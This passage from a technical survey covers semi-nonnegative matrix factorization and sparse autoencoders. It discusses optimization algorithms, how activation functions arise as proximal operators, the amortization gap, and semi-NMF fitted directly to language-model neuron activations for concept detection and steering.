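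with a squared error of $2\delta^2$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the wedge between the two directions opens toward a half-plane, which two directions can never generate. Meanwhile the coefficients of the third point grow without limit. At $\delta = 0.01$ the error is only 0.0002, but the third point is the sum of two nearly opposite vectors, each about 50 units long.

Gillis and Kumar consider such cases unlikely. There is a reason to think that they are common when $m \ge 2$ and the data fail the half-space test. Start from any semi-NMF and push the directions away from their mean $\bar d$. For $t > 0$, the new factors

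$$d_i' = d_i + t(d_i - \bar d), \qquad z_i' = \frac{z_i + t \bar z}{1 + t}$$

give the same reconstructions, where $\bar z$ is the average coefficient in the code. If a code had at least one active latent, all its latents are now active. The sign constraint then no longer restricts small changes to that code. So in an optimal solution, every point with an active latent must already be fitted as well as the same directions could fit it with coefficients of any sign.

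The earlier matrix with columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ cannot meet this condition at a low error. If the two directions are independent, the condition requires them to fit every active point exactly. They cannot fit all three, so at least one point has every latent off, which makes the squared error at least 1. If the two directions lie on a single line, the error is also at least 1. Without the condition, two well-chosen, nearly opposite directions can bring the error as close to 0.38 as we like, though no pair reaches the limit.

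An L1 penalty solves the problem if the directions have unit length, because very large coefficients then incur a large penalty. Limiting the number of active latents does not solve it, because no code in the $\delta$ example uses more than two latents, and the coefficients could therefore grow even under TopK with $k = 2$.

### Multiplicative updates and coordinate descent

Practical algorithms alternate between updating $D$ and $Z$. Ordinary least squares gives the best $D$ for a fixed $Z$. The algorithms differ in how they improve $Z$ for a fixed $D$ while keeping $Z$ nonnegative.

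Ding and colleagues multiply every coefficient by a positive factor. Let $P = D^\top X$ and $G = D^\top D$. For any matrix, the superscript $+$ keeps the positive entries and the superscript $-$ keeps the sizes of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Their update is

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} \sqrt{\frac{(P^+ + G^- Z)_{ij}}{(P^- + G^+ Z)_{ij}}}.$$

The denominator minus the numerator is half the derivative of the squared error with respect to $z_{ij}$. So the factor is above 1 when a larger coefficient would reduce the error, below 1 when a smaller one would, and equal to 1 when the derivative is zero. The method needs no step size, and a coefficient that starts positive cannot become negative.

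Ding and colleagues show that the error never rises by constructing a simpler function that is never below the error and equals it at the current codes. The update moves the codes to the minimum of that function, where the error is no higher than before. They run about 100 iterations.

The update multiplies each coefficient by a factor, so a coefficient of zero stays at zero. In the clustering example, with points $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(2,2)$, if k-means groups the first and third points, the directions are $(2,1)$ and $(0,2)$. Adding some of the second direction would reduce the third point's error, but its coefficient there is zero and cannot change. From this start the squared error can never fall below about 1.53, although two directions can fit the points exactly. Ding and colleagues prevent this by adding 0.2 to every entry of the k-means codes before the first update.

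They also prove that any limit of the updates satisfies an optimality equation, in which the product of each coefficient and the derivative of the error with respect to it is zero. A coefficient stuck at zero satisfies this equation even if raising it would reduce the error. Gillis and Kumar therefore object that a steadily falling error does not guarantee convergence to a stationary point, where no small permitted change reduces the error to first order. They add that the denominator in the updates can become zero and that the method converges slowly.

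Their alternative is coordinate descent, which solves for one row of $Z$ at a time. For latent $i$, subtract the contributions of all the other latents from the data and call the remainder $R_i$. The best coefficients for that latent, written as a row, are

$$z_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \frac{d_i^\top R_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\right).$$

The method projects each remainder onto the direction and sets negative coefficients to zero. In the three-point example, the third point minus its first contribution is $(2,2) - (2,1) = (0,1)$. Projecting this onto $(0,2)$ gives a coefficient of 0.5, so the latent immediately becomes active, whereas multiplicative updates would leave it at zero. A full pass takes nearly the same amount of computation as a multiplicative update.

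Gillis and Kumar state that coordinate descent converges to a stationary point as long as $D$ and $Z$ keep full rank, and that 100 to 500 iterations usually give good results. The stationary point may not be the best solution. For example, if the data are the numbers 3 and $-2$ and the starting direction is $-1$, the codes are 0 and 2, and least squares returns $-1$ again. The algorithm stays at a squared error of 9, although the direction $1$ gives an error of 4. The starting point therefore matters. Gillis and Kumar found that coordinate descent also had trouble moving away from raw k-means codes, so they kept the added 0.2.

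### Starting from the singular value decomposition

The proofs about exact factorization suggest two better-informed starting points for coordinate descent. The first computes the SVD with $m-1$ directions and adds the extra direction. Coordinate descent never increases the error, so the result is at least as good as the best unconstrained fit with $m-1$ directions.

The more useful initialization computes the SVD with all $m$ directions and applies the half-space test to the approximation. If the approximation passes, the recipe above turns it into a semi-NMF with the same error, which is optimal because no factorization with $m$ directions can have a lower error. If it fails, the method searches for the smallest number $\varepsilon$ that, when added to all the SVD codes, makes them pass. This takes at most ten rounds of linear programming at the precision Gillis and Kumar chose. Coordinate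 descent then starts from the adjusted codes, but the result is not guaranteed to be optimal.

Gillis and Kumar also show when to expect the approximation to pass. Suppose that $X$ itself passes with a unit vector $y$, so that $y^\top x_j$ is the distance from $x_j$ to the hyperplane. The approximation also passes if it moves every data vector by less than its distance to the hyperplane. Using more directions makes this more likely because it improves the approximation. Once the approximation passes for some $m$, it passes for every larger $m$.

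The method nearly always succeeds on nonnegative data. It succeeds for any $m$ if the data do not split into groups of vectors that share no nonzero entries, because the leading singular vector is then positive. Gillis and Kumar therefore doubt whether semi-NMF of nonnegative data makes sense, since the solution is only a transformation of the SVD. The solution is also a transformation of the SVD for mixed-sign data whenever the method succeeds. The optimal directions then span the same subspace that the truncated SVD finds, so the sign constraint does not affect the subspace.

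### How the algorithms compare

Gillis and Kumar tested four ways to initialize coordinate descent on random 100-by-200 matrices, with $m = 20$ and $m = 80$. They generated 500 matrices for each setting and ran each initialization once per matrix. They measured the gap, which is the percentage by which the error $\|X - DZ\|_F$ exceeds that of the best unconstrained fit with the same number of directions. A gap of 0 percent proves the solution is optimal, but a positive gap may be unavoidable.

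In one experiment, the matrices had rank 90 and passed the half-space test. With $m = 80$ and 100 iterations, random starts ended on average 5.5 percent above the unconstrained optimum, and k-means starts ended 1.9 percent above it. The half-space start reached the optimum. The start with the extra direction did worse than both the random and k-means starts, despite its guarantee.

Gillis and Kumar added Gaussian noise to matrices of rank $m$, with a standard deviation five times the average size of an entry, and the half-space start still came within 0.01 percent of the optimum every time. This is partly because the codes were uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which places the data far from the boundary of a half-space. At twice that noise level and $m = 20$, only 0.4 percent of runs came this close, but 86 percent did with 200-by-100 matrices, which have fewer data vectors in more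 dimensions.

For matrices of pure Gaussian noise, the truncated SVD never met the condition that guarantees success. Random and k-means starts were slightly better than the half-space start at $m = 20$, where all the average gaps were near 1 percent. At $m = 80$, the half-space start was the best of the four.

Results on real data follow a similar pattern. The table gives the gap in percent after 100 iterations, averaged over ten runs for random and k-means starts. CBCL has 2,429 face images, and the other two data sets contain both positive and negative values.

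| Data | $m$ | Random | k-means | SVD with extra direction | SVD with half-space test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBCL faces | 49 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Ionosphere | 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Ionosphere | 5 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Ionosphere | 10 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Wave | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Wave | 5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Wave | 10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0 |

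Most of the gaps are below 2 percent. Even an ordinary random start comes close to the SVD, which supports the view that requiring nonnegative codes reduces accuracy only slightly. The half-space start is best in most rows, but the Ionosphere result with three directions shows that other starts are worth trying when the truncated SVD fails the test.

These optimal solutions are not sparse. For a 100-by-200 matrix with 80 latents, the recipe usually leaves only 80 zeros among 16,000 coefficients (0.5%). Gillis and Kumar suggest also requiring sparse codes, because that would suit clustering better. This requirement would, however, remove the free choice of codes that makes their exact solution possible.

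### A claimed analytic optimum

*A Globally Optimal Analytic Solution for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Lu, 2025) claims a globally optimal solution for both nonnegative and mixed-sign data, without iterative optimization. The method takes the truncated SVD approximation with $m$ directions, then selects $m$ points whose cone is meant to contain all the approximated data vectors. If the cone always contained them, the error would always equal that of the truncated SVD.

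The method cannot always work. With a single direction, the SVD fits the numbers 3 and $-2$ exactly, but the best semi-NMF has a squared error of 4. The general claim also conflicts with the hardness proof, because a polynomial-time method that always worked would imply P = NP. Lu describes semi-NMF as NP-hard in the introduction but does not discuss the conflict or cite the 2015 paper by Gillis and Kumar.

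The gap is in the step from the SVD to nonnegative codes. Lu asserts without proof that a suitable set of $m$ directions exists whatever the signs of the data, which the half-space test can rule out. The proof of optimality covers only the claim that the SVD is the best unconstrained approximation, which is a standard theorem. It assumes that the competing solution differs from the SVD only by a small rotation, but this assumption is unnecessary for that theorem and does not make the codes nonnegative.

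Gillis and Kumar had already shown that the target is usually attainable for nonnegative data. But Lu does not prove that the selected points produce nonnegative codes when there are more than two directions. The experiments do not test the mixed-sign claim, because both datasets (a small synthetic set and the chemical measurements of 178 wines) are nonnegative.

The comparison with iterative semi-NMF is also weak, because the iterative method evidently failed to get close to a good solution. On the wine data with seven directions, Lu reports an error of 8.5 for the new method and 69.6 for the iterative one. An unconstrained factorization with six directions reaches 14.0, and the bound from the extra direction guarantees that a semi-NMF with seven can match this.

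For mixed-sign data, Lu's algorithm moves the origin to $v_0$ before choosing directions. Given the data 3 and $-2$, it sets $v_0 = -2.05$ and returns the direction 5.05. The paper's formula for the codes omits $v_0$ and gives 0.59 and $-0.40$, but codes must be nonnegative. Subtracting $v_0$ from the data first gives codes of about 1 and 0.01 and an exact fit. The corrected factorization is $X \approx DZ + v_0$, with $v_0$ added to every column. This is semi-NMF with an offset, which is also the form of a sparse autoencoder's decoder. The hardness proof for plain semi-NMF does not cover the version with an offset.

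## ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK as solutions of penalized problems

Semi-NMF treats the code matrix as a free variable, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes each code with a fixed formula. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that this formula is one step of a standard algorithm for finding sparse nonnegative codes. The activation function determines which sparsity penalty the step uses.

Suppose we already have a dictionary $D$ and an offset $b$. We can then code each activation vector separately by solving

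$$\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - b - Dz\|^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where $R$ is small for sparse codes and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This is the sparse coding problem. (Because of the factor ½, $\lambda$ here is half the weight in the SAE loss given earlier.)

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that activation vectors actually are sparse nonnegative combinations of feature directions. In their example, a language model must combine "muddy footprint" and "broken window" to predict "burglary". They justify the nonnegativity constraint by arguing that the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent an unrelated or contradictory concept.

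### Three penalties and their proximal operators

The proximal operator of a penalty $r$ maps a vector $u$ to the best compromise between staying near $u$ and keeping the penalty small:

$$\mathrm{prox}_r(u) = \arg\min_v\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|v - u\|^2 + r(v).$$

Zhu and colleagues make $r$ infinite when any entry of $v$ is negative, so the result is nonnegative. They derive each of the three activation functions from a different penalty.

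**L1.** With $r(v) = \lambda\|v\|_1$, we can solve for each entry separately by minimizing $\frac{1}{2}(v-u)^2 + \lambda v$ over $v \ge 0$. The derivative is zero at $v = u - \lambda$. If that value is negative, the function increases over the whole allowed range, so the minimum is at zero. The solution is $\max(u - \lambda, 0)$, a ReLU shifted by $\lambda$.

**L0.** The penalty is now $\lambda$ for each nonzero entry, whatever its size. If we keep a positive entry, its best value is $u$, which adds $\lambda$ to the objective. Setting it to zero adds $u^2/2$ instead. Keeping it is therefore better when $u > \sqrt{2\lambda}$, which gives JumpReLU with threshold $\theta = \sqrt{2\lambda}$.

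**A limit of $k$ entries.** This problem allows at most $k$ nonzero entries and does not penalize them. Keeping a positive entry lowers the objective by $u_i^2/2$, and negative entries must become zero in any case. The best choice is therefore to keep the $k$ largest positive entries, as TopK does.

The table applies all three to $u = (1.2, 0.5, -0.9, 0.3)$, with $\lambda = 0.32$ and $k = 2$.

| Penalty, with nonnegativity | Activation function | Result |
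|---|---|---|
| L1 | ReLU shifted by 0.32 | (0.88, 0.18, 0, 0) |
| L0 | JumpReLU with threshold 0.8 | (1.2, 0, 0, 0) |
| at most two nonzero entries | TopK | (1.2, 0.5, 0, 0) |

The L1 penalty reduces the entry 0.5 to 0.18. The L0 penalty removes it, because keeping it would add 0.32 to the objective, while removing it adds only 0.125. TopK keeps it unchanged because its limit on nonzero entries allows a second one.

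All three set $-0.9$ to zero, although it has the second-largest absolute value. Without the sign constraint, the L1 operator is soft thresholding, which would return $-0.58$ for this entry. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) compares soft thresholding to a "signed" ReLU with a bias. Zhu and colleagues propose the activation function AbsTopK, which would keep 1.2 and $-0.9$.

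### The encoder as one step from zero

The sparse coding problem is harder than these examples because the squared error involves $Dz$, so the coefficients affect one another. The proximal gradient method deals with this by alternating two operations. It takes a gradient step on the squared error and then applies the proximal operator of the penalty:

$$z_{t+1} = \mathrm{prox}_{\mu\lambda R}\left(z_t + \mu D^\top(x - b - Dz_t)\right),$$

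where $\mu$ is the step size. Starting from $z_0 = 0$ with $\mu = 1$, the first step gives

$$z_1 = \mathrm{prox}_{\lambda R}\left(D^\top(x - b)\right).$$

This is already an SAE encoder, with $W = D^\top$. In the L1 case, the shift by $\lambda$ is a bias of $-\lambda$ on every latent. One step usually gives only a rough solution, so Zhu and colleagues replace $D^\top$ with a free matrix $W$ and learn the biases. Some SAEs keep $W = D^\top$, including those in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

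If the directions are orthonormal, no correction is necessary. Since $D^\top D = I$,

$$\|x - b - Dz\|^2 = \|z - D^\top(x-b)\|^2 + \text{a constant},$$

where the constant does not depend on $z$. The sparse coding problem is then exactly the problem that defines the proximal operator, so the first step solves it. But the directions of an overcomplete dictionary, with $m > d$, cannot be orthonormal.

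With an overcomplete dictionary, the unit step can increase the objective. Let the directions be $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, and let $x - b = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The inner products with $x - b$ are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the L1 step gives $(0.9, 0.7, 0.7)$. The step computes each latent as if the others were zero, so together they produce $(2.02, 0)$, about twice $x - b$. The objective rises from 0.5 at $z = 0$ to 0.75. The best code is $(0.9, 0, 0)$, which has an objective of 0.095.

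A unit step cannot raise the L1 objective if the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$ is at most 2. For $m$ unit-length directions, the eigenvalues sum to $m$ and at most $d$ of them are nonzero, so the largest is at least $m/d$. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at least 4 for the smallest of Bussmann and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries and at least 32 for the largest.

A smaller step avoids the overshoot but does not improve the support. With $\mu = 0.4$, the first step in the example gives $(0.36, 0.28, 0.28)$, which is the earlier code multiplied by 0.4. The objective is 0.11, close to the optimum, but three latents are active instead of one. The second and third coefficients reach zero only after about 90 steps. The example supports the warning in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) that wrong codes lead to wrong interpretations however good the reconstruction is.

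An SAE need not use a unit step or set $W = D^\top$, so these failures do not carry over directly, but they do show why the weights have to be learned. The proximal derivation explains the form of the encoder but does not guarantee that a trained encoder finds good codes.

### Shrinkage and the weight of the L1 penalty

The L1 operator subtracts $\lambda$ from every coefficient it keeps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present, and low but sometimes positive when the feature is absent. Lowering the bias removes the false activations but also reduces the true ones by the amount the bias was lowered. A JumpReLU threshold removes the false activations and leaves the rest unchanged.

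In the three-direction example, an encoder with $W = D^\top$ needs a bias of $-0.8$ on the second and third latents to keep them off for the input $(1, 0)$. If all latents have this bias, the first coefficient falls from 1 to 0.2. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.8 returns $(1, 0, 0)$.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the ordinary ReLU as the L1 operator in the limit $\lambda \to 0$. They argue that this explains why JumpReLU and TopK, whose penalties do not vanish, perform better. This interpretation does not fit how researchers train ReLU SAEs. For example, the training loss in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* includes an L1 term to encourage sparse codes. If $\lambda$ were zero, only the nonnegativity constraint would remain, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the operator would then no longer encourage sparsity.

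The activation function cannot tell us the value of $\lambda$ anyway, because

$$\max(a, 0) = \max\left((a + \lambda) - \lambda,\ 0\right)$$

for every $\lambda$. A ReLU with a free bias is therefore the L1 operator for all values of $\lambda$ at once. The training loss sets the actual weight, by pushing $W$ and the biases toward codes with a small L1. In the training objective of Zhu and colleagues, $\lambda$ appears in both the encoder and the loss, and they note that the two values can differ in practice. Their experiments do not include a ReLU SAE, so they do not test the explanation.

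Shrinkage is a more plausible reason for ReLU's disadvantage, but not the whole reason. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a test in which the decoder stays fixed and an optimizer adjusts the active coefficients to improve the reconstruction. The ReLU SAEs' coefficients tended to grow, as expected if the L1 penalty had shrunk them. The TopK SAEs' coefficients changed less and did not tend to grow. However, the adjustment closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. It also noticeably improved the TopK SAEs' reconstructions, so the coefficients from their encoders were not optimal either.

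### Thresholds and shared budgets

JumpReLU does not have this ambiguity about $\lambda$, because a bias cannot produce a jump. By the L0 derivation, a threshold $\theta_i$ corresponds to a penalty of $\theta_i^2/2$ for using latent $i$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train a separate threshold for each latent but use a single $\lambda$ in the loss, which raises the question of how these per-latent penalties relate to $\lambda$.

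The average loss over the data gives a gradient for the threshold $\theta_i$, although the loss on a single input does not. Raising $\theta_i$ switches the latent off for inputs just above the threshold, which lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ per input but usually increases the squared error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this trade-off from inputs whose pre-activations lie in a narrow window around the threshold. The gradient is zero when the average increase in squared error equals $\lambda$.

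With orthonormal directions and $W = D^\top$, setting a coefficient of size $\theta_i$ to zero adds $\theta_i^2$ to the squared error. The threshold is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which differs from $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ only because the loss here omits the factor ½. In an overcomplete dictionary, the increase in error also depends on the contributions of the other active latents. Different latents can then have different thresholds, even though the loss penalizes each active latent equally.

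BatchTopK, the method of Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the $nk$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. This is still a proximal operator, but the constraint applies to the whole code matrix, so the code of one input depends on the other inputs in the batch.

Take $u = (1.2, 0.5, -0.9, 0.3)$ again with $k = 2$, and put it in a batch with $(0.2, -0.4, 0.1, 0.9)$. The batch keeps its four largest entries, so $u$ keeps 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the other vector is $(1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4)$ instead, $u$ keeps only 1.2.

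An interpretation of an input should not depend on the other inputs in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to JumpReLU after training, with one threshold for all latents. They set the threshold to the smallest positive activation in a batch, averaged over many batches. The smallest positive activations in the two example batches are 0.3 and 0.6, so the threshold would be 0.45 and the code of $u$ would be $(1.2, 0.5, 0, 0)$. The SAE thus trains with a limit on the number of active latents per batch and then runs with a fixed penalty per active latent. In their GPT-2 and Gemma experiments, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

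### The amortization gap

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write SAE training as two nested problems. The outer problem chooses $D$ and the codes to minimize reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The inner problem requires the codes to be the encoder's output. Training an SAE is therefore sparse semi-NMF with an offset, restricted to code matrices that the encoder can produce.

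Researchers call the extra loss from using one learned function for all inputs the *amortization gap*. In the earlier SAE example, the code $(1.2, 1.0, 0)$ had a loss of 0.30. For the same dictionary and offset, the best code is about $(1.22, 1.22, 0)$, with a loss of 0.247, so the gap for that input is 0.053. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and training finds an optimal code for each activation vector.

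O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the usual encoder is not expressive enough to recover every sparse code. Their proof is for a ReLU encoder without biases. A version with biases and nonnegative codes takes four steps:

1. Suppose that $x = Dz + b$ and that the encoder recovers every code $z$ with at most two nonzero entries. The pre-activations are $Qz + c$, where $Q = WD$ is an $m$-by-$m$ matrix.
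2. If only latent $i$ is active, with coefficient $t$, its pre-activation $tQ_{ii} + c_i$ has to equal $t$. This holds for every positive $t$ only if $Q_{ii} = 1$ and $c_i = 0$.
3. If latents $i$ and $j$ both have coefficient 1, the pre-activation of latent $i$ is $1 + Q_{ij}$. It has to equal 1, so $Q_{ij} = 0$.
4. Therefore $Q$ is the identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $WD$ has rank at most $d$, so this is impossible when $m > d$.

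The argument uses only the fact that an active latent's coefficient equals its pre-activation, so it also applies to JumpReLU and to TopK with $k \ge 2$. With $k = 1$, step 3 does not apply, and TopK with $W = D^\top$ recovers every code that has a single active latent if the directions are distinct unit vectors.

The theorem covers a case in which better methods exist. O'Neill and colleagues assume enough dimensions for compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to guarantee that the codes are recoverable in principle. The rank argument also does not apply to an encoder that repeatedly refines its estimate. However, the theorem is a worst-case result about exact recovery of all sparse codes. Earlier work showed that simple encoders can, with high probability, identify which entries of a code are nonzero when the codes are random and the weights start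 close to the true dictionary. The gap between simple encoders and better methods on real activations has to be measured.

### Measuring the gap

One way to measure the gap is to keep a trained decoder, discard the encoder and compute the codes with a stronger algorithm. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this with gradient pursuit, a method for sparse approximation. One decoder then gives results at many levels of sparsity without retraining.

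O'Neill and colleagues first used synthetic data, so that they knew the true codes. The data had 16 directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. Their score was the average absolute correlation between each true latent and the learned latent matched to it. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. When they supplied only the true dictionary, optimizing each code separately gave the best score. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored over 10 percent higher than the others on the codes.

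These results support the theorem, but the size of the gap may not carry over to semi-NMF. O'Neill and colleagues drew the nonzero coefficients from a normal distribution centered at zero, so about half of them were negative. A nonnegative code cannot represent those coefficients, however well it is optimized. The small scale does not explain the gap, which was slightly larger with 1,000 directions in 200 dimensions.

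They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. They rated interpretability by having one language model explain each latent and a second use the explanation to predict which examples would activate the latent. The F1 score measures the accuracy of these predictions, with a maximum of 1.

| Encoder | Normalized squared error | Mean active latents | Dead latents | Median F1 |
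|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer and ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Network with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error than the ordinary SAE and used fewer active latents, so the linear encoder does seem to limit the SAE on real activations. It also had twice as many dead latents (latents that never activate). The iterative method is hard to compare with the others because it used far fewer latents. Its codes had no exact zeros, so O'Neill and colleagues counted only coefficients above $10^{-5}$. They suspect they had not optimized this method well. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so none of these differences measures the encoder's contribution alone.

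The high F1 score weakens one argument for simple encoders, that a more powerful encoder might find features the language model does not use. But features can be interpretable without being identifiable. Nelson and colleagues gave their SAE an encoder with several refinement steps. On synthetic data, these steps were crucial for learning nearly the same dictionary and codes in every run, but they made both less consistent on activations from Pythia-160M, a language model, and DINOv2, a vision model. They still gave the lowest reconstruction error that the paper reports for language model activations.

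Nelson and colleagues attribute the dictionary's instability to the optimization rather than the encoder's expressiveness. Alternatively, a more flexible encoder may be able to represent more of the equally good factorizations, some of which a simple encoder rules out. Their results do not settle which explanation is right, but they show that a better fit can come with a less stable dictionary.

### Supports that an encoder can produce

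Because the encoder is a fixed function, it limits each latent's possible supports. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when its pre-activation exceeds a fixed value, so its support is a half-space, the set of points on one side of a hyperplane. Hindupur and colleagues infer that using these SAEs means assuming that concepts are linearly separable. If no hyperplane separates a concept's inputs from the rest, no single latent can be active on exactly those inputs.

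A TopK latent is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest. Hindupur and colleagues describe its support as a union of pyramids, which suits concepts that differ in angle. However, TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which is a poor match for a model in which some concepts need one direction and others need several. The days of the week, for instance, can lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for some concepts than for others.

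The directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ show the difference between separation by hyperplanes and separation by angle. Suppose $W = D^\top$ and the inputs, measured from $b$, are multiples $t\,(1, 0)$ of the first direction. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.9 activates only the first latent when $t$ is between 0.9 and 1.125. Shorter inputs activate nothing, and longer ones activate all three latents. TopK with $k = 1$ activates only the first latent at every length.

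Different weights would not solve JumpReLU's problem. When $t$ is less than 0.8, the input lies inside the triangle whose corners are the offset and the tips of the other two directions. Any half-space that excludes the three corners also excludes the whole triangle, so if the first latent is off at the corners, it is off for these inputs too.

Semi-NMF has no such restriction, because it can choose each coefficient separately. This lets it mix latents with a shear, which adds a positive multiple of latent 2's coefficients to those of latent 1 and corrects the dictionary so that the product stays the same. The new latent 1 is active whenever either of the original latents was. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the inputs that activate it form the union of two half-spaces, which is not a half-space unless one contains the other. The encoder therefore usually cannot reproduce the mixed codes exactly,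 even though they are nonnegative and fit equally well.

The restriction is weaker when latent 2 is active only on inputs where latent 1 is also active. The union is then the support of latent 1, so the encoder can produce the right support. It still cannot match the coefficients exactly, because their slope changes where latent 2 becomes active, but the mismatch may be small if latent 2 is rarely active or has small coefficients.

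## Semi-NMF fitted directly to network activations

Semi-NMF fitted directly to activations has no encoder, so the region where a latent is active need not be a half-space or any other fixed kind of region. A researcher can collect activation vectors, factor the matrix they form and use the resulting codes. Researchers have compared this approach with SAEs on language and vision models.

### Signs inside a network

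The choice between NMF and semi-NMF depends on where in the network the data come from. An MLP block first computes a vector of neuron activations $a$ from its input $h$ and then maps it back to the residual stream:

$$a = \phi(W_{\text{in}} h), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{out}}\, a.$$

If $\phi$ is a ReLU, the activations are nonnegative and ordinary NMF applies. Plain semi-NMF would add little, because its best solution for nonnegative data is usually a transformation of the SVD. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU with a minimum of about $-0.17$, so its activations can be slightly negative.

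Many recent models have gated MLPs, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, write the gated activations as

$$a = \psi(W_{\text{gate}} h) \odot (W_{\text{in}} h),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The second factor is a linear function of $h$ that can take any value, so a neuron can be strongly negative. The residual stream also has both signs. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) rejects NMF for this reason and uses semi-NMF on the representations of a model that handles images and text.

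### Directions made of a few neurons

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to the neuron activations of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of SAE latents, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. Each column of $X$ holds the activations for one token in these 200 sentences. They factored several layers of each model separately, with 100, 200, 300 or 400 directions. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per MLP, so these dictionaries have far fewer directions than dimensions, while SAE dictionaries usually have more.

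The algorithm alternates between least squares for $D$ and the multiplicative update for $Z$. At each step it also keeps only the largest 1 percent of the entries in each direction, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. For GPT-2 Small it keeps 5 percent, or about 154 neurons. Because entries are set to zero, the error is no longer guaranteed to fall. On Llama, the algorithm took an average of 3,325 iterations to converge from random starts and 1,484 from k-means starts, with similar results.

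An SAE has sparse codes, whereas this method makes the directions sparse and doesn't limit how many latents are active on a token. Sparse directions also restrict mixing, because a combination of two directions generally involves the neurons of both, which exceeds the limit on neurons per direction unless the two groups overlap heavily. The method is therefore more constrained than semi-NMF, which only requires the codes to be nonnegative, so its results are not evidence about the effect of nonnegativity alone.

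### Detecting a concept

To label a latent, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the inputs with the largest coefficients for that latent and asked for a description. It then wrote five sentences that express the described concept and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they recorded the highest cosine similarity between the latent's direction and any token's activation vector. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average similarity on the concept sentences to the average on the neutral ones.

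More than 75 percent of the semi-NMF latents had a positive score across layers and models. With 100 directions on Llama, the mean score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6. Scores generally rose with more directions, but they fell in layer 12 of Gemma.

Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with two SAE baselines. The first used 100 randomly chosen latents per layer from large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. For the second, they trained their own SAEs with 100 latents on the same neuron activations as the factorization. Semi-NMF scored about as well as the public SAEs, or better, and generally outscored the small ones. The paper plots these comparisons and gives exact averages only for semi-NMF.

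Neither baseline isolates the effect of the method. The public SAEs have many more latents and were trained on far more text, but on activations from a different part of the MLP. Semi-NMF may also have had an advantage because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the sentences it was fitted to and the test sentences. The small SAEs had the same data and number of latents as semi-NMF, but 200 sentences is very little for training an SAE. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 small SAEs and had trouble finding settings that avoided both dense and dead latents. The small SAEs also had no limit on the number of neurons in each direction.

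### Steering

In the steering test, the language model continued the prompt "I think that" while the researchers added a multiple of one direction. They tried both signs of the direction at seven strengths, chosen by how far the intervention moved the model's output distribution. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the continuations expressed the concept and how fluent they were, each from 0 to 2. The researchers kept each latent's best result over the 14 settings and used the harmonic mean of the two ratings as the main score.

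The comparison included difference-in-means, a supervised method whose direction for a concept is the average activation on 72 sentences about that concept minus the average on 72 neutral sentences. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means.

However, the absolute scores were low. On Llama, the semi-NMF average ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2. The test in later layers is also somewhat circular for all the methods, because GPT-4o-mini described each latent from the vocabulary tokens that its direction most promotes or suppresses, and the steering test then checked whether the direction produced text that fit this description.

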